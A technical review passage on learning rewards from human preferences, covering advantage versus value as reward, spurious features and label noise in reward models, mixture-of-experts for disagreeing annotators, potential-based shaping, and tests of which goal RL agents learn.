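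In general, an undiscounted agent never ends the episode if any loop has a positive total score, and always ends it if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues tested this rule in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They compared an agent that maximised the sum of the scores with one that simply took the highest-scoring action. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. The rule correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of these, and both were close to optimal in the other two.

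They also tried adding zero-reward steps after the end of an episode to the compared segments. This moved the best score in each state closer to zero, but not all the way. Subtracting the best score in each state would make it exactly zero, but they advise against this because it could change the optimal policy if people had judged by partial return.

Marklund and Van Roy show that the advantages of any policy, not just the optimal one, can serve as rewards. Using the advantages of a policy π̄ lowers the value of every policy by the value of π̄, so their order doesn't change. A person could therefore judge each action by whether it improves on what the agent usually does, without knowing what would be best.

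This result holds only if the person's beliefs about the environment are correct and the environment stays the same. Suppose pushing the left door was the best action when the agent learned its rewards, so that action had an advantage of 0. If someone then locks the door, the learned reward for pushing it is still 0, while the reward for walking to the other door is negative. The agent therefore maximizes its learned reward by pushing the locked door forever.

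The reverse mistake is also possible. Suppose staying in a good state gives a reward of −0.1, while leaving it gives a reward of 0 but leads to a bad state where every step gives −1. A person who judges by partial return prefers the step that leaves. A learner that assumes this preference reflects advantage infers that leaving is the best action.

### Value mistaken for reward

Using a state's value as its reward is more dangerous, and Marklund and colleagues show how easily this happens. Suppose a person compares two single steps from the same state and prefers the one that leads somewhere more promising. The reward of the shared starting state cancels, so the choice depends on the difference in value between the two next states. A learner that assumes partial return treats this difference as a difference in reward. With unlimited comparisons of this kind, the learned reward equals the value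 function plus a constant. With longer segments, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

The mixture can also depend on which pairs people see. In an example from Marklund and Van Roy, one action has reward 0 and another has reward 0.5. If clips of the first action end in a state with value 1 and clips of the second end in a state with value −1, people prefer the clip of the first action about 82% of the time. If people see such pairs often enough, the learner gives the higher reward to the worse action.

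The three-state example of Marklund and colleagues, with specific numbers filled in, shows how much damage this can do. An agent in a waiting state can try to move to an intermediate state, and each attempt succeeds 1% of the time. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step, and from there the agent can go to the goal. The goal gives a reward of 100, and the agent then returns to the waiting state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to stay in the intermediate state, which yields −1 per step.

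Relative to the waiting state, the goal has a value of about 99. The intermediate state has a value of about 97 because it is one step from the goal. If these values are used as rewards, staying in the intermediate state earns 97 per step, while completing the cycle earns an average of only 1.9. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state, which is the worst policy available.

Even a small amount of confusion between reward and value can make staying earn more than the full cycle. If the reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, staying earns about 1.9 per step and the full cycle about 1.0. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing leads to the worst policy if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

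They identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable. The first is that some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. The second is that other states have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them any number of times. A goal that ends the episode is an extreme case of the first property. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward, and it climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) uses the same game to illustrate the problem.

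Advantage is a safer reward than value because it includes a subtraction. An agent rewarded with value receives reward for every step it spends in a promising state. An agent rewarded with advantage gains reward when it enters such a state and loses the same amount when it leaves. Advantage therefore acts as a potential, whereas value acts as the kind of plain bonus that made the bicycle go round in circles.

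Dynamical distance learning also uses a value, −d(s, g), as its reward. This is harmless within a single trip if the distances are exact and the environment is deterministic, but it can fail if the agent's return spans several trips. Suppose a delivery robot receives a new goal 20 steps away as soon as it completes a delivery. During each delivery, the distance falls from 20 to 0, so the average reward is −10 per step. Hovering one step from the current goal gives a reward of −1 per step, so the robot never delivers anything. If the robot were instead rewarded for each delivery, with the negative distance as a potential, hovering would earn it nothing.

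## Spurious features and wrong labels

In practice, reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, usually of a narrow range of behaviour, and some of the labels are wrong. The usual check is to count how many held-out comparisons the model predicts correctly, but a model can pass this check and still train a bad policy.

Suppose a robot has to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Let x be the spoon's position on a line through the head, with the mouth at 0 and negative values in front of the face. The true reward is −|x|. If all the recorded attempts approach from the front, x is always negative and −|x| equals x. A model that learns x as the reward therefore predicts every comparison correctly, including those held out for testing. But behind the head, at x = 10, the true reward is −10 and the learned reward is 10, so a robot that maximises the learned reward pushes the spoon past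 the mouth.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found almost exactly this error in a simulated feeding task. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* was the first systematic study of causal confusion in rewards learned from preferences, where a model relies on features that merely accompany success.

### Accurate models that train bad policies

The main experiments used three simulated tasks: moving the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues recorded a skilled policy while replacing between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, so the attempts ranged from expert to entirely random. A program then compared pairs of attempts using the true reward. The largest training set contained all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 attempts, and the test set contained 1,770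 pairs from 60 others.

For each task, the researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. The last two columns show how the learned reward scored the two policies.

| Task | Test pairs predicted correctly | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on true reward | Learned score of first policy | Learned score of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
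| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy the higher score. The reinforcement learning algorithm had therefore optimized the reward successfully, and the failure came from the reward itself.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun as fast as it could. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly affected its predictions for recorded attempts, where speeds were moderate. But the policy could raise the speed far beyond anything in the recordings, and the speed term then outweighed everything else in the predicted reward.

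A reward that depends on one visible quantity is easier to learn. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot has to run forward, the true reward is essentially forward speed, which the model received as an input. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward ranked policies roughly as the true reward did.

### Distractors, capacity and missing information

Tien and colleagues then varied the model's inputs. Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the force applied, so joint angles and speeds are distractors. Removing all the distractors greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost linearly as the researchers added more of them back. In the feeding task, removing distractors did not help, because the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is also needed to predict the reward.

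Larger networks did not reliably help either. In one comparison, a larger reward model used its extra capacity to fit the recorded behaviour more closely. Its distance from the true reward was 0.21 on the training data, against 0.23 for a smaller model, but 0.71 against 0.60 on the states that the trained policies visited.

Missing information hurt performance the most. When the feeding robot's reward model could not observe the food, the policy brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded 4.0% of the time. A policy with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward, so the robot could do the task without seeing the food. With full information, the learned reward led to 97.3% success in this test, and the paper does not explain why this is so much higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment.

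The itch-scratching model's inputs contained all the information it needed. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. The model did not learn to combine these conditions, even with more data and larger networks. Adding an input that indicated whether the robot had just scratched greatly improved performance, but someone has to write the program that computes that input, which is much of the work of writing a reward.

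The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the policies' behaviour from the recorded behaviour and used it to estimate the KL divergence, a measure of difference that is zero when two distributions are identical. For feeding, the divergence was 4.7 when the reward model received all the information and 45.7 when it received none about the food. For scratching, adding the scratch indicator reduced the divergence from 15.6 to 8.6.

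Tien and colleagues tried penalising the policy for visiting states unlike those in the training data, using the classifier's estimate as the penalty. Performance got worse, apparently because the agent exploited errors in the classifier too. They also tried collecting new labels during training, which had helped Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten attempts by the latest policy with one another and with the old recordings. Test error stayed very low, but the policies still performed poorly. This test was preliminary, so a better way of choosing which attempts to compare might still help.

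RoboReward's false successes in the bowl task show a similar gap between judging recordings and training a robot. Other progress models can miss stalls and lost progress. The 2026 method that asks people why they made each choice addresses the problem more directly, because their reasons can indicate which feature mattered.

### Errors that depend on what the judge sees

Wrong labels can make a spurious feature more harmful. When Tien and colleagues simulated a judge who was more likely to err on close pairs, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. The reward model predicted preferences on test pairs at least as well as one trained on perfect labels, but the policy trained on it was far worse. In the noise experiments, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

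Most research on wrong labels assumes random flips, where every answer has the same chance of being wrong. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let the chance depend on the pair. If an ideal judge would choose A with probability p, and N(A, B) is the chance that the answer is reversed, the actual judge chooses A with probability

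p(1 − N(A, B)) + (1 − p)N(A, B).

If N is constant, labels are flipped at random. For example, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to N = 0.05. In the new study, N was higher for pairs that looked alike, had very different motor forces, or received almost equal scores from the reward model.

The difference matters because of how algorithms detect wrong labels. RIME, a leading method for noisy preferences, treats labels as suspect when they strongly contradict the reward model. If the model gives A a 95% chance of being preferred to B and the label is B, the loss is −log 0.05, or about 3.0, which is high enough to stand out. If the model gives A only a 55% chance, a wrong label has a loss of 0.80 and a correct one 0.60, which are too close for any threshold to separate reliably.

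Li and colleagues trained RIME on three simulated walking and running tasks, using a program as the judge and reversing between 10% and 40% of its labels. The table shows the average return over five runs with 30% of labels reversed, where higher is better.

| Which labels were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs that looked alike | 517 | 381 | 214 |
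| Pairs with very different motor forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Pairs the reward model scored almost equally | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Pairs that looked alike and had similar scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Structured errors did more damage than random flips on two of the tasks and less on Walker. The eight kinds of structured error did more damage in 20 of 24 comparisons when 10% of labels were wrong, but in only 11 of 24 when 20% were wrong. Individual runs varied widely, so small differences in the table mean little.

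Some of these errors are more severe than a person's would be. In the fourth row, the program reversed the label of every pair whose scores differed by less than a certain amount, so all the answers about the closest pairs were wrong and more data could not average the errors out. A person who can't tell two clips apart would guess, and be right about half the time. Random flips at 30% leave most answers correct for every kind of pair, so the model still learns the right order. For another of the eight kinds of error, the researchers tuned the mixture of errors separately for each task and error rate, which probably exaggerates its effect.

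Filtering can even make performance worse. On HalfCheetah with 40% of labels flipped at random, RIME had a return of 309, compared with 234 for PEBBLE, which has no filter. When the errors fell on pairs that looked alike and had similar scores, RIME's return dropped to 0.04, while PEBBLE's was 280. This is an extreme case, and on Quadruped with 10% of labels wrong, RIME beat PEBBLE under every kind of error.

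In the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, vision-language models made errors that were less harmful than random ones. The smallest of three models mislabeled 45.8% of the image pairs it compared, mostly pairs of nearly identical images. An agent trained on its labels reached a return of −201, whereas an agent trained with the same share of labels flipped at random reached −2,237. In a harder task, moving a ball into a goal with a robot arm, even the largest model mislabeled 29.6% of the pairs, and no agent solved the task. The results for the larger models come from single runs.

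Someone who knows which pairs a judge tends to mislabel can leave them out. On Walker, discarding the most similar pairs worked better than RIME when the researchers knew the error rate. At error rates of 30% and 40%, discarding half the data helped even when they didn't know the rate. In practice, someone would first have to find out what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

None of these experiments used a goal-conditioned policy. The main tasks involved walking and running, and the additional Meta-World tasks each had a fixed goal, such as pressing a button. A goal-conditioned reward model could face a further problem, because a judge may be reliable for only some goals.

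### Annotators who disagree

Two people may also give opposite answers because they want different things. One might prefer the robot that runs faster, another the one that looks more stable. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, address this with a mixture of experts, a network with several parts that can specialise. Four experts each score every step of a segment, and another part, the router, looks at the whole segment and decides how much weight each expert gets:

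r_t = g₁r_t¹ + g₂r_t² + g₃r_t³ + g₄r_t⁴,

where r_tᵏ is expert k's score for step t and the weights g add up to 1. The total over the segment goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. An additional loss keeps the router from sending everything to one expert.

The labels for the running and maze tasks came from 100 crowd workers, and those for the robot-arm tasks from 10 annotators. Yuan and colleagues used each reward model to label recorded behaviour and then trained a policy on the recordings. With only one expert, the method is identical to PrefMMT, an earlier model, so the middle columns show the effect of adding experts. The last column shows results for a version of RIME adapted to recorded data.

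| Tasks | Four experts | One expert | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six running tasks, normalised score | 83.5 | 77.4 | 67.3 |
| Two mazes, normalised score | 55.0 | 48.6 | 30.8 |
| Five robot-arm tasks, success rate | 74.6% | 73.4% | 62.5% |

(The paper prints 84.3 for the first entry, but its six results average 83.5. Its text also names the one-expert model as the winner in the smaller maze, while its table has the four-expert model ahead by 65.1 to 60.4.)

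Two further tests on the running tasks support the idea that diversity matters. The one-expert and four-expert models did about equally well with labels from only 10 of the 100 workers. Adding workers without adding comparisons made the one-expert model worse but hardly changed the four-expert model. When the researchers also reversed 30% of the labels at random, the four-expert model kept 88% of its original score and the one-expert model kept 74%.

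The router's input is the segment, not the identity of the person who judged it. If half the workers prefer clip A and half prefer clip B, the model's best prediction for that pair is 50%, however many experts it has. The experts can learn to weigh speed and stability differently across situations, but not across workers. The policy also receives a single reward, so no one can choose between the two preferences. Some of the improvement may come from the larger network, since the comparisons didn't include a one-expert model of the same total size.

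The mazes are goal-reaching tasks, and the four-expert model's lead there is encouraging. But the policy is not described as taking a goal as input, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would handle workers who agree about only some goals.

### Wrong answers in a potential

When a program can reliably recognise success, there is a safer use for a doubtful score. It can serve only as a shaping potential, as in Müller and Kudenko's work of June 2026 with vision-language models. They convert the learned score r(s) into the potential

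Φ(s) = 0.9 σ(r(s)),

where σ is the logistic function, and set it to zero in terminal states. Reaching the goal earns 1, so even if the previous state had the highest possible potential, finishing still earns at least 0.1. The theorem also allows the potential to change during training, so the system can keep learning from new answers and recompute the shaping rewards of stored experience.

Suppose the judge wrongly gives a useless state a potential of 0.9, while the starting state has 0.1. With γ = 0.99, moving to the useless state earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.791. Each step spent there then earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009. An agent that stays forever gets a discounted total of 0.791 − 0.891 = −0.1 from shaping, the same as for any other behaviour. If the 0.9 were the reward itself, the agent could collect it on every step, for a discounted total of about 90, and would have no reason to leave.

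The theorem therefore guarantees that neither wrong labels nor spurious features change the optimal policy. Similarly, HuGE tolerates noisy answers because its policy is never trained to maximise the learned score.

The theorem doesn't prevent wrong labels from slowing learning. In their door-opening test, Müller and Kudenko varied label accuracy from 0% to 100%, with 20 runs per setting. More accurate labels led to faster learning, with clear gains from 60% upwards. Below 50%, the agents tended to start out worse than with the sparse reward alone. Müller and Kudenko also report that all the shaped agents outperformed the unshaped ones, presumably later in training, and suggest that even misdirected shaping may have made them explore more. This result comes from one task, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

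Shaping also doesn't correct a bad task reward. If the program that checks the feeding robot tests only whether the spoon has reached the mouth, an attempt that spills the food on the way still counts as a success, and shaping preserves that mistake.

Each agent in these experiments learned a single task, although the object's position varied. In a goal-conditioned version, the potential would also depend on the goal, Φ(s, g). The theorem would apply to each goal separately because the goal stays the same during an episode. With hindsight relabelling, the algorithm would have to recompute the shaping rewards for each substitute goal.

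### Testing which goal an agent learned

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching the red cross in training mazes that each contain one. The goals "go to the red thing", "go to the cross" and "go to the red cross" all earn the same reward in these mazes. Finding out which goal the agent has learned requires testing it in a maze where they conflict.

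In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents from images to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. Some training mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either, within 200 steps. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects for 100 episodes each. The objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals.

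They then calculated Elo scores for the objects, with a separate set for each agent. GoalLadder uses Elo scores to summarise a judge's opinions, but here they summarise the agent's behaviour. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near ties. The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore fairly consistent, although training did not require this.

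The agents often pursued only part of the training goal. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Shape generally mattered more than colour, which fits earlier findings about this kind of image network.

Brown and Young also fitted a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and training on one object raises the value of similar ones. Under the fitted similarities, if all values start at zero and training on a red cross runs to completion, a blue cross would get about 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond about 29%. With one set of 57 parameters for all the agents, the model predicted the preferred object in 88% of pairs that were not near ties.

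An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal's other feature. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, it valued red more strongly but crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. These effects could matter for preference learning, where the reward model keeps changing and the agent may spend its early training on a mistaken goal. The experiment did not test this possibility, because its reward was correct throughout each stage.

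A reward model's accuracy can't reveal any of this. In these mazes the reward was exact, so a reward model that reproduced it would have scored 100% on any set of comparisons, and the agents would still have gone after crosses or red things. Accuracy measures whether the reward model agrees with the judge about recorded behaviour, while the maze test measures what the policy does when features that used to occur together no longer do. With a learned reward, the reward model and the policy can both learn the wrong feature, and not necessarily the same one.

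The agents had no separate goal input, and each sequence of goals had only one training run. All the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm in one kind of maze, so the preference for shape may not carry over to other systems. A goal-conditioned agent would have to be tested on many requested goals, since it might follow colour for one and shape for another. In the valve task, for example, one could request an image and offer two equally reachable states, one with the right valve angle but the wrong finger positions, and the other with the reverse. The agent's choices would show which part of the image it treats as the goal.
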